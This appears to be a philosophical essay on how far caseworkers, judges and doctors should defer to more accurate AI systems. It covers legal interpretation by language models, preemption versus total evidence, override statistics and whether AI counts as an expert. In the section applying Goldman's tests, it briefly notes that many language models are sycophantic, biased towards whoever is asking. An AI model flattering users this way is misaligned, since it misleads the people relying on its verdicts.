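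The argument from the students seems weak to me because it relies on status. A medical student may wash her hands more faithfully than a senior surgeon, but that doesn't suggest that washing hands is a mistake. Students could be worse than judges at running a trial or telling when a witness is lying and still be better at ignoring a defendant's nationality.

The argument about bad results is stronger, but it needs evidence that judges depart from the law in the cases where following it would do harm. The war crimes experiment provides little such evidence. The judges' leniency depended on who the defendant was, but they left this out of their reasons, so no appeal court could have checked whether it came from wisdom or prejudice. The evidence from the accident case is more mixed. Klerman and Spamann found that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to cap it, and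 these judges may well have felt that an injured person should be made whole. But in a summary they wrote for a blog post by Lutzi (2023), they also say that judges who were supposed to use South Dakota's standard tended to apply the older place-of-accident rule instead, possibly just because they knew it best.

Discretion also justifies departures from the answer key better under South Dakota's test than under Wyoming's. South Dakota's test requires a judge to find the state with the most significant relationship, which leaves some room for disagreement. Wyoming's rule, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, leaves almost none, yet nearly a quarter of the decisions under it were wrong. In his lecture, Posner accepts that some of the judges made plain factual or legal errors.

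Norton's account of her own work suggests a third possibility, that a judge can object to a bad result without departing from the law. She says that if the law and the evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will do it reluctantly. She might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider, and she warns the lawyers beforehand so that they can settle. On this view of judging, the 52% looks bad for the judges. Someone who thinks legislatures should fix unfair laws, rather than judges case by case, will probably agree.

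But the same person should be uneasy about what Katz and Zamir found. The models they tested largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide justly, whereas people in the study balanced the two. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference to the models, though asking them to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do softened their decisions somewhat. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have overtaken. If the newer ones share the trait, an office that must apply a rule and also make exceptions for hardship could get a model to do either, but not both together.

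Posner attributes the models' behaviour to their learning from judicial opinions, which contain the "official story" of how judges decide. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study wrote opinions that left out the factor that had influenced their decisions. A model trained on such opinions would learn to decide the way judges say they do. Whether that is a defect depends on whether the official story describes how judges ought to decide, which lawyers have argued about for more than a century.

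### Language models as readers of legal text

A court may want help with only part of a case, such as the meaning of one word. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, had to consider whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" applied to installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered that the installation was landscaping. Google's Bard gave the same answer. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion suggesting that judges might consider such answers as evidence of a word's ordinary meaning.

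The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already proposed something similar for contracts. One of their examples is a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The couple disagreed about whether the first petition counted or a later one. Arbel and Hoffman gave an OpenAI model the agreement and asked it which petition counted. The model assigned a probability of 94.72% to the word "second" and 0.68% to "first".

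Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), raise two objections to this practice, one of which they call the reliability gap. When they re-examined the published examples, they found that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of the question could change the answer, often by enough to alter who would win. Jonathan Choi found something similar when he put five legal questions to ChatGPT in 2,000 wordings each. On this view, the figure of 94.72% may depend a lot on how somebody happened to phrase the question.

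Their other objection, the epistemic gap, would remain even if the answers never changed. They compare it to finding the temperature of the sun by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal. Even an enormous survey that gave the same result every time would only measure what shoppers believe. Likewise, a model's answer about "landscaping" is useful to a court only if it matches how the relevant speakers use the word, and Grimmelmann and colleagues think nobody has established that it does. They add that a well-written answer is no evidence of a match, because models can produce persuasive legal prose without doing the reasoning it describes.

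The people they criticise can reasonably reply that courts already rely on worse methods. Newsom points out that judges can pick whichever dictionary definition suits them and rarely explain their choice, whereas a judge who consults a model can publish the question and the full answer. Surveys of real people are expensive, and Arbel and Hoffman present their method as workable for courts with few resources, though they say it still needs validation and should not replace the judge. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes an event where Newsom and the other panellists agreed that a language model should not make the final decision in a dispute.

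The reliability gap may be closing. Arbel and Hoffman's model is several generations old, and GPT-5 gave the correct answer in every version of the accident case. But those versions differed in their facts, while Grimmelman and colleagues complain about changes in wording. A court would need to test the effect of wording separately by asking the same question in many ways.

The epistemic gap is harder to close, as a later case of Newsom's illustrates. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. His sentence would be longer if he had "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked three models for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required some tangible force, through bodily contact or a device. By that definition the robber seems not to have restrained the cashier, yet the court held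 that the longer sentence applied. The answers may be good evidence of how people use the phrase, and a survey could check that. But neither the answers nor a survey can show whether the court was wrong about the law, because a court may have reasons to read a phrase differently from an ordinary speaker.

### When the system is right and the answer key is wrong

A system that is better than the people who mark it will look worse than it is. This happened in physics when Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists for *TheoPhysEval*. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with access to the web and software tools, solved 49 of them. The researchers at first believed it had got several others wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the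 specialists' own solutions. Once the specialists corrected these, the model's answer proved right every time.

If there had been four such errors (the paper doesn't give a number), the first marking would have given the model 45 out of 50, and a weaker model that made the same errors as the specialists could have scored higher. So defenders of the superiority argument reasonably say that a system's apparent mistakes may be its markers' mistakes. They could say the same about the accident case or a benefits tribunal.

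Physicists could settle the matter without deferring to the model or taking a vote because of how they had set up the problems. Every answer was a number, or a set of numbers, too specific to guess. Where the natural answer was a formula, which people can write in many equivalent ways, Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the quantities in it and asked for the result. Two people who get different numbers can compare their calculations, find the step where they differ, and check it.

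Even in physics, this works for only part of the job. *PHYRD* (2026), another set of physics problems from the same month, rests on the premise, explained in its introduction, that a matching number does not establish that the argument behind it is valid. Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions did not fully specify their conventions, and had to accept more than one answer. The only problem Astra failed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution involves some play on the terms of the question. When questions were loosely specified, marking the answers began to require judgment.

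Rechecking disagreements also finds fewer of the errors when the answer is yes or no than when it is a number. Two people who make separate mistakes in a long calculation will rarely get the same wrong number, so an error by either person usually shows up as a disagreement. But if both are wrong about whether to pay a claim, they always agree. In the running example, if *c* is 30, the system and the caseworkers disagree about 130 claims and are both wrong about another 50. An office that reviewed all 130 disagreements would miss those 50 errors.

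Reviewing a case more carefully can't settle every disagreement over a contested legal standard. Suppose the system classifies the claimant with the former husband as living with a partner, and a panel of senior caseworkers disagrees. The first step should be to look for a mistake. The panel may have missed a statement in the file, or the system may have misread the regulation. But even with the same facts and the same text, they may differ over how much minding the children should count against paying no rent, and rechecking a calculation won't resolve that.

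Some legal philosophers, most famously Ronald Dworkin, have held that even hard cases have right answers. If they are correct, a system could find an answer that every judge had missed. Unlike Astra, though, it could not show this in a way its opponents had to accept. An appeal court can end the argument by ruling for one side, but a later court can overrule it even if no one has discovered a new fact or an error in arithmetic.

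The office can still sort its disputed claims into those where one side overlooked or misread something and those where the two sides weigh the same facts differently. If the system is usually right in the first group, it is more accurate than the caseworkers on those claims. In the second group, the office needs a reason other than accuracy to prefer the system's decisions.

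## Deciding how far to believe a more accurate system

Suppose the office has tested its system well, and the figures of 92% for the system and 85% for the caseworkers hold up. A caseworker reads a file and concludes that the office should pay the claimant, then sees that the system has refused the claim. According to premise 2, she should believe the system. The premise doesn't settle how sure she should be, or what she should do with whatever in the file made her think otherwise.

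Philosophers asked how far to believe doctors and scientists before anyone asked the same about software. Some defend preemption, the view that the caseworker should put her own reasons aside once she knows the authority's verdict. On the total evidence view, she should treat the verdict as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows.

### Putting one's own reasons aside

The best-known version of preemption comes from Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. Her thesis, as quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, is that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for me to believe it too, and that this reason "replaces my other reasons" on the matter instead of being added to them. Zagzebski took the idea from Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher who used it to explain the right to command. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey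 2018) recounts one of her examples, in which a driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver still knows that she is late, but she does not weigh the law against her hurry or the price of a ticket.

Zagzebski's account also requires content-independence, which means that my reason for believing an authority doesn't depend on what it believes. If it had believed the opposite, I would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. The office's track-record reason is also content-independent, since the office could defend an award to this claimant in exactly the words it uses to defend the refusal.

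The main argument for preemption is Raz's track-record argument, which is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose the system and the caseworkers make mistakes independently, so the system is equally likely to get a claim wrong whether the caseworker gets it right or wrong. Their results on 1,000 claims would be as follows.

| | Caseworker right | Caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 782 | 138 |
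| System wrong | 68 | 12 |

The caseworker and the system disagree about 206 claims. If the caseworker always sticks to her own view, she gets 850 claims right. If she gives the system's view enough weight to change her mind in half of the disagreements, but picks that half no better than chance, she gets 885 right. If she changes her mind every time, she gets 920 right. Raz concludes that she can match the authority only by letting its judgment replace hers altogether.

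Zagzebski also cites evidence from psychology, as Lackey reports. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people asked to guess the next flash tend to guess green 75% of the time. Rats choose the more common option every time, so they are right 75% of the time. People who guess green 75% of the time are right only 62.5% of the time if their guesses are unrelated to the flashes (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

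The argument for preemption is strongest for people whose judgment is poor in a way that weighing won't fix. Lackey, who rejects preemption, gives the example of someone who knows he is bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs the colleague's opinion against his own, he has to use the same bad judgment to do it.

But Lackey points out that the argument only supports following the authority every time, which a person can do without discarding any reasons. A caseworker who weighs everything, and finds each time that the system's verdict outweighs the rest, also gets 920 claims right. She could do better by following the system except when she knows that it is wrong, which she can know only if she has kept considering her own reasons. Raz sets this possibility aside by assuming that no other relevant information is available, but in a benefits office there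 is nearly always some.

Zagzebski accepts that some advice is too absurd to follow. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, you should stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice seems absurd only because of what you already know about pills, which Zagzebski says you should put aside when deferring to an authority. Lackey says that comparing the advice with that knowledge "just sounds like weighing".

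Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* tries to defend preemption by narrowing it, so that an expert's judgment displaces only reasons that belong to the expert's field. Jäger's survey of the debate, *Epistemic Authority* (2022), lists reasons a layperson could still use: other authorities may disagree, the expert may have made a mistake in logic, or the claim may have implications that another discipline has shown to be false. This lets the patient refuse the pills, but it helps the caseworker much less, because nearly all of the caseworker's reasons for disagreeing with the system are about benefit claims, which are the system's own field.

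Grundmann also warns against trusting the feeling that something is obviously false. Adding 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator would let it sit 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people expect hardly any gap. A caseworker who overrode every result that struck her as outrageous would reject this correct answer.

### What a disagreement should do to confidence

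Even a caseworker who always follows the system has to decide how sure to be. Assume again that errors are independent, and that each side is equally reliable on good and bad claims. Assume also that the claim was as likely to be good as bad before anyone looked at it. When the two sides disagree, the system is right in 138 of 206 cases, about 67%. When they agree, they are right in 782 of 794 cases, about 98.5%.

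On the preemption view, the caseworker should be 92% sure in both situations, because her own verdict no longer counts. On the total evidence view, she should be only 67% sure of a refusal she disagrees with. She follows the system either way, since 67% is better than 33%, but the difference affects what she should do next. At 92% it may be reasonable to send the letter, but at 67% the one-in-three chance of wrongly refusing somebody is a good reason to phone the employer first.

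The 92% is correct as an average over all 1,000 claims. But for someone who knows whether the caseworker agreed, it is too low for 794 of them and too high for the other 206.

Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, makes a similar objection without numbers. An expert doctor tells a patient, Fiona, that she has condition A. A talented intern who is not quite an expert has examined the same evidence and tells her that she has condition B. Leonard thinks Fiona should be at least slightly less confident that she has A than if she had seen only the doctor. A preemptionist has to deny this, because on that view the doctor's word cancels the intern's.

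Katherine Dormandy objects to preemption in cases where the authority and I agree. As Jäger explains it, when an authority believes something and I have a good reason of my own to believe it too, the two reasons together can make it more probable than the authority's word does alone. Preemption would make me discard good support for a belief that I am going to hold anyway. Leonard considers and rejects a compromise in which I keep the reasons that favour the authority's verdict and ignore only those against it. This compromise is inconsistent with the office's figures, because the caseworker's confidence has to average 92% over all the claims. If agreement raises it to 98.5%, disagreement must lower it below 92%.

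Preemptionists can fairly reply that the system and the caseworker use the same file, so their errors may not be independent. Constantin and Grundmann argue in *Epistemic Authority* that learning what an authority believes typically gives a layperson reason to think someone better at the job has already evaluated her evidence. If so, she should no longer rely on that evidence directly, because she would be counting it twice.

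The office can test whether this is true of its own staff. The answer depends on *c*, the number of the system's 80 mistakes that a caseworker would have avoided. When the two disagree, the system is right in 70 + *c* cases out of 70 + 2*c*. If their mistakes are independent, *c* is 68, which gives the 67%. If *c* is 30, the system is right in 100 out of 130 disagreements, or 77%. If *c* is about 7, the system is right about 92% of the time, so a caseworker's dissent is no reason to doubt it and preemption gives the correct answer. The office could estimate *c* by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the disagreements.

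The assumption of even odds also matters. In the earlier breakdown of its mistakes, the system refuses 200 of 1,000 claims, 60 of them wrongly. Suppose that caseworkers are 85% accurate on good and bad claims alike, and that their errors are independent of the system's. They would have paid 51 of the 60 claims the system wrongly refused, and 21 of the 140 it rightly refused. A caseworker who disagrees with a refusal is therefore right in 51 of 72 cases, or 71%, even though the system is more accurate overall. If the office refused claims only when both the caseworker and the system rejected them, it would make 50 mistakes instead of 80. The two views lead to different decisions here, and the office does better by weighing both judgments.

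A preemptionist could use *Expert Authority and Its Assessment (2025)* to reply that expertise covers a whole field but authority has to be settled question by question. On that account, the system might have authority over caseworkers when it awards a claim but not when it refuses one. The reply is sensible, but it requires the caseworker to find out a lot before she may put her own reasons aside.

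In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren defends preemption but rejects the track-record argument for it. Raz's original example was a decision about selling shares, where failing to decide has the same result as deciding not to sell. Someone forming a belief can also suspend judgment. A caseworker who suspends judgment on all 206 disagreements holds 12 false beliefs, compared with 80 if she always believes the system, but she also gives up 138 true ones. An office must eventually pay or refuse a claim, but it can often hold the claim for a few days while somebody makes inquiries.

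Keren also thinks that being more reliable than someone else is not enough to deserve their belief. If a confused student knows that a classmate is slightly less likely to be wrong, but still very likely to be wrong, the student has no good reason to believe the classmate. For the same reason, a system that is a few points more accurate than caseworkers who are often wrong might not deserve anyone's belief. This is part of the question of whether a system counts as an expert.

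Keren's own case for preemption starts from the idea that trust rules out precautions. Parents who install cameras all over the house as a precaution don't trust the babysitter, and a person who weighs all the other evidence as a precaution doesn't trust the speaker. Jäger answers that trust comes in degrees, and that people can relax their precautions without abandoning them. That seems right, and the case for full trust is weaker still with software, because checking a computer system's work doesn't wrong it, whereas a babysitter might reasonably resent the cameras.

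### Lange's four conditions

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies this debate to automated systems. Lange thinks that some AI systems may already be epistemic authorities, because they are reliably better than people in a narrow field, but argues that users should not let the systems' verdicts replace their own reasons. This is partly because the usual objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine. A long record of success may lead users to assume that the system has considered everything they know. Human experts sometimes hesitate or contradict themselves, which warns the listener, while many systems present every result with the same apparent confidence. And a doctor who gives up her own reasoning for an unexplained diagnosis has no other reasoning to replace it. This last worry applies better to a bare risk score than to a current language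 model, which can give extensive reasons, though they may be bad ones.

Lange's alternative is that users should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference under any of four conditions:

1. The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system. An office that tested its system on employees' claims should not rely on it for a fisherman who is paid a share of the catch.
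2. There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a habit of confusing people who have the same name.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. For example, the caseworker may have learned on the phone that the payslip belongs to somebody else.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, though it involves less weighing than the name suggests. A user who finds that none of the four conditions applies defers, and the view has no rule for lowering confidence when a somewhat less reliable colleague disagrees. It is also unclear whether 85% is "comparably reliable" to 92%. Jäger says that someone who is right 80% of the time would not normally be an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, but gives no figure for how large the gap must be. Still, most caseworkers in a benefits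 office could answer four questions, while hardly anyone there would calculate odds for each file.

The fourth condition probably matters most to claimants. In *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, Popowicz contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with asking a doctor about an illness. A layperson has nothing useful to tell Higgs about particles, but a patient has direct knowledge of their symptoms that the doctor may lack. Benefits claimants are more like patients. They know who sleeps in the flat and which job ended in March, and a caseworker who ignored all such information would lose evidence the office may have no other way to get.

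Lange also expects that staff who have to watch for the four conditions will keep the skills needed to notice a mistake. This gives an office a reason for human oversight based on accuracy, without relying on any moral argument. But it is a good reason only if people tend to override the system in the right cases.

### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book began the long comparison of formulas with clinicians, also described the best case for overriding a formula. If an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the equation. The equation has no term for broken legs, the injury is not in doubt, and anyone can see what it implies.

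Suppose that in 5% of claims a caseworker knows a crucial fact of this kind that the system lacks. On those claims she is right 95% of the time, while the system is right only 50% of the time. The following figures show how many of 10,000 claims the office would decide correctly.

| Policy | Correct decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the system | 9,200 | 92% |
| Override it in the 500 broken-leg claims | 9,425 | 94.25% |
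| Override it in 3,500 other claims as well | about 9,103 | about 91% |

In the 500 broken-leg claims, the caseworkers get 475 right and the system would have got 250 right, so overriding it gains 225 correct decisions. The system must then be right on 8,950 of the other 9,500 claims, or 94.2%. If the caseworkers also override the system on 3,500 of those ordinary claims, where they are right 85% of the time, they get 2,975 right. The system would have got about 3,297 right, so these overrides lose 322 correct decisions, more than the 225 gained on the broken-leg claims.

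The gain disappears once caseworkers take over about 2,440 ordinary claims, roughly five for every real broken-leg case. So the office can tolerate quite a few needless overrides before a ban on all overrides would be better. But as systems improve, each needless override does more harm, because the system was more likely to be right.

In practice, it is hard to tell a broken leg, meaning a decisive fact the system doesn't have, from a hunch. A payslip with the wrong person's name on it is a broken leg, but a claimant's honest tone on the phone probably isn't, because the caseworker doesn't know how many honest-sounding claimants turn out to be entitled. *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science* by Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones.

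### How well people choose when to override

Bail courts offer some of the best evidence on how far to believe a more accurate system, because judges there often see an algorithm's recommendation and can reject it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether judges' overrides made decisions more accurate. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges made less accurate decisions than it would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

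Some bail cases do involve "broken legs", unusual facts that the algorithm misses and that justify overriding it, and some judges can find them. But a judge considering an override should start from the fact that 90% of judges do it badly, and feeling confident is weak evidence of being in the other 10%.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with an AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI, but tended to make the results worse than the AI's when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

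In an office whose system scores 92% and whose caseworkers score 85%, letting caseworkers override the system may therefore bring accuracy below 92%. This is not a firm prediction, because many experiments give the person and the AI the same information, so the person can't find a decisive fact that the AI lacks. The office's caseworkers can find such facts by making a phone call.

In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not reliably do so. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated its prediction as independent of what they had already seen, although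 both came from the same images. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case to either the radiologist or the AI, not both.

This is awkward for the total evidence view. The view can be correct about what a perfectly rational radiologist would believe and still be poor advice for real radiologists, who count the same evidence twice, as preemptionists fear. A preemptionist could reasonably say that people who weigh evidence badly should do it less often. But the same experiment also counts against ignoring everything except the AI's verdict, since the contextual information helped.

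Randomised trials of whether language models help doctors have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, barely above the 74% of those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either group, so the doctors mostly failed to benefit from having a more accurate source available. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Doctors using GPT-4 did not measurably outperform the model alone in either trial, and today's models are considerably stronger than GPT-4.

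Evidence that people override good systems too often supports deferring to a system only if it is more accurate than the person using it. In the Dane County bail trial, the risk score alone did worse than the judges, so a judge who responded to that evidence by adopting every recommendation would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often.

An office can improve its overrides without settling the philosophical argument. It could ask any caseworker who overrides the system to write down what fact the system lacked, and later check a random sample of those decisions. If overrides based on a phone call to an employer usually turn out right and overrides based on a claimant's manner usually turn out wrong, the office will know which kinds to allow.

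### A proof that can be checked

People don't need to decide how far to believe a system when they can check its answer. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

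Mathematicians did not need to know how often Claude is right, because its record has no bearing on whether this proof is correct. A mistake on line nine million would invalidate the proof even if Claude had never made one before. Mathematicians also did not have to weigh Claude's word against their own hunches about prime numbers. People who accept the proof do rely on the checking program, and they assume that the formal statement at the end means the same as Riemann's conjecture. But they can use the same program to check anybody's proof, and the statement is short enough for experts to read for themselves.

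The caseworker with the refused claim can do a little of this. If the system gives an income and a limit, she can compare them, and she can look at the name on the payslip. But no program can check every step from "he stays four nights a week and minds the children" to "she lives with a partner". For that part, she has only the system's record and her own reading of the file.

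## Deciding whether a system counts as an expert

People are used to accepting an expert's verdict without following the reasons for it. A benefits office that calls its system an expert is asking claimants to trust the system as they already trust doctors and surveyors. Whether it deserves that trust depends on what expertise requires besides scoring well on tests.

An expert must also meet a standard of competence that is the same for every listener. In the earlier breakdown of the system's mistakes, 840 of the 1,000 claims were good, so an office that paid every claim without reading it would have been right 84% of the time. The caseworkers were right 85% of the time, only one percentage point better, so beating them is not enough to make the system an expert.

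The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the best-known account of expertise in a 2001 article, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* In his account, an expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than most people do. She also has many true beliefs about it, so knowing slightly more than an ignorant crowd isn't enough. And she can use what she knows to answer new questions.

A system's score on ordinary claims is little evidence of how well it judges unusual ones. Suppose an employer pays a woman every four weeks, so that once a year two paydays fall in the same month. Anyone who knows what an income limit is for can see that she hasn't become richer. A system that learned from monthly payslips may conclude that her income has doubled and refuse her claim. If only three or four claims in 1,000 are like this, the system can get them all wrong and still score 92%.

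### Goldman's tests applied to a system

Goldman asked how a layperson who can't judge a subject herself can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence she can use: the arguments each expert offers and how well each answers the other, agreement from other experts, appraisals by qualified assessors (including degrees and licences), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

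The same problem arises when two AI systems disagree. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) recommends treating a system as if it were a human witness to answer such questions, without believing that it is one. Scientists use models this way, relying on them only where they resemble the real thing. So each of Goldman's tests needs checking to see whether it still works when the "expert" is software.

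A layperson usually can't tell whether an astronomer's theory is right, but she can check whether an eclipse happens at the predicted time. Track records like this work better for systems than for people, because an office can run thousands of old claims through a system in an afternoon and count the mistakes, while a surgeon can't be retested on old patients. Unlike a surgeon's record, though, a system's record may belong to an earlier version, since a vendor can replace the model overnight and go on advertising the old results.

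Assessment by independent evaluators can also help establish whether a system is an expert, as it can for a person, if the evaluators can examine the system. Passing an exam, however, is weaker evidence of other abilities in a model than in a person. Someone who passes a law exam can usually do much that the exam didn't test, because people who can't do those things tend to fail. A model may have passed because the exam questions were in its training data.

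A second system's agreement adds little evidence if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the office buys a second system, also 92% accurate, and it refuses the same claim. If the two make mistakes independently, and the claim was as likely to be good as bad beforehand, the refusal is now about 99% likely to be right (0.8464 ÷ 0.8528). If both products run the same model under different brand names, the probability stays at 92%. Goldman made this point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them, since even a thousand of them agreeing with him adds no evidence that he is right.

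The test for interests mostly applies to the people behind the product, since software has no financial interests of its own. A vendor who charges a fee for every fraud detected, for example, has a reason to set the detection threshold low. Many language models are also sycophantic, which can bias them towards the person asking. Bell mentions this as a complication for anyone relying on them.

Arguments are the least useful of the five. A bare risk score comes without any. A language model can argue at length and answer objections, but Goldman worried that a layperson would mistake quick, polished debating for knowledge, and language models produce fluent text very easily, as Llama 3's answers in the Wisconsin bail study illustrate.

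### When people give a system authority

Few people see the results of such tests, and they may treat a system as an authority for other reasons. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy about "algority", their word for the tendency to give algorithms authority that might otherwise go to human experts. Respondents rated general statements such as "I can rely on the system" and then considered imaginary situations. In one, they had been falsely accused of a crime and had to choose who would try them. The options included a judge, a jury, an AI that calculates the probability of guilt, and a panel of judges using such an AI.

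People who trusted automation in general were more likely to expect AI to make fewer errors than renowned experts (a correlation of 0.22) and more inclined towards AI in the criminal case (0.18). Both correlations were weak, and general trust accounted for at most about 5% of the variation in answers. Respondents who cared more about respect for authority were slightly less inclined towards AI in the criminal case (−0.11). Milella and Cabitza consider the effects too small to make much practical difference.

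The sample isn't representative either. The researchers began with computer science students in Milan, and more than 60% of respondents were under 26. The last answers date from January 2024, when the available systems were much weaker than today's.

A larger and better survey would still show only when people attribute authority to a system, but whether the system deserves authority depends on how well it performs. People's general trust or distrust of machines can lead them to trust a bad fraud detector or ignore a good one. Milella and Cabitza recommend that designers use appropriate cues to strengthen users' sense of dealing with a skilled counterpart, and they mention a proposal for "professional credibility indicators" to increase doctors' trust in AI. Such cues help if they reflect how well the system performs. If a vendor puts the same badge on a system that is right 92% of the time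 and one that is right 80% of the time, users of the worse system will trust it more than they should.

### Whether a system can be an expert at all

Several philosophers think that no score would make a system an expert. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that expertise requires understanding, as well as intellectual abilities that AI systems do not show. They rely on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the abilities and character of the person who has it. They argue against the idea that people can have a duty to rely on a system because its predictions are very accurate.

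They do leave room for expertise that involves AI. If a person makes a system part of her own thinking, the two form a hybrid that can be both an expert and an authority. In the benefits office, the caseworker would contribute her grasp of what income limits are for, and the system patterns from 10,000 old files. But a caseworker who signs whatever the system produces hasn't made it part of her thinking. The hybrid may also be less accurate than the system alone, as Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's results suggest, in which case an office might have to choose between the expert hybrid and the more accurate system.

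How much the argument rules out depends on what "understanding" means. If it means handling unfamiliar questions and finding other people's mistakes, some systems now have a good deal of it, as GPT-6 Astra's physics results show. If it means consciously grasping why something is so, no test result could establish that a system has it, and a claimant would have trouble seeing what difference it made to her claim.

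Rico Hauswald's *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) argues that language models can be epistemic authorities even if they have no beliefs. On the usual definition, an authority knows or understands much more than a novice, and a language model without beliefs can do neither. But people's relationships with language models closely resemble novices' relationships with human authorities. According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald sees three ways to resolve this conflict: deny that the models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition. Hauswald chooses the third. On the new definition, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to the truth.

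Hauswald's definition is a sensible account of why someone may believe a model, but it also fits reading a thermometer, and nobody thinks a thermometer is an authority on the weather. Bell objects that redefining terms in this way does little to answer people's questions about AI, such as which of two systems to believe. A claimant could accept the definition and still not know whether the system is reliable about claims like hers.

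One of Mizrahi's two reasons for not calling language models experts is that they may be "bullshit machines". Following Harry Frankfurt, philosophers use "bullshit" to mean talk produced without concern for whether it is true. Mizrahi argues that if a model's output is bullshit, it doesn't deserve respect as a sign of truth. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rightly trust its readings. Indifference to truth is a good reason for suspicion when nobody has measured how often the output is wrong, but the error rate is better evidence once somebody has measured it.

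Mizrahi also argues that something that can't take responsibility for its outputs, or be held accountable for them, should not count as an authority. A defender of Hauswald could reply that accountability makes people careful, so they make fewer mistakes, which a test would pick up anyway. People also keep trusting a good map after the surveyor has died and can no longer answer for it, though Mizrahi could respond that the surveyor was accountable while drawing it. The point about responsibility therefore seems weak as an argument about belief. It is much stronger as an argument about decisions, because a claimant who has lost her rent money needs somebody to answer for the mistake, however rare such mistakes are.

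Boisseau (2026) argues against the popular analogy between AI and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also think that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. For example, a laboratory can test a language model like an instrument, by asking it the same question 1,000 times and measuring the spread of the answers, and a user can then ask it to defend an answer, as she would ask an expert.

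### Medicine and the reliabilist reply

*Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2026) starts from Popowicz's view that a doctor's authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice. It argues that medical AI uses a different method, because AI finds statistical correlations, while medicine also looks for causes and for evidence that they are at work. The paper concludes that, until medical practice finds a way to incorporate this difference, doctors should use AI as a tool under the authority of medical practice.

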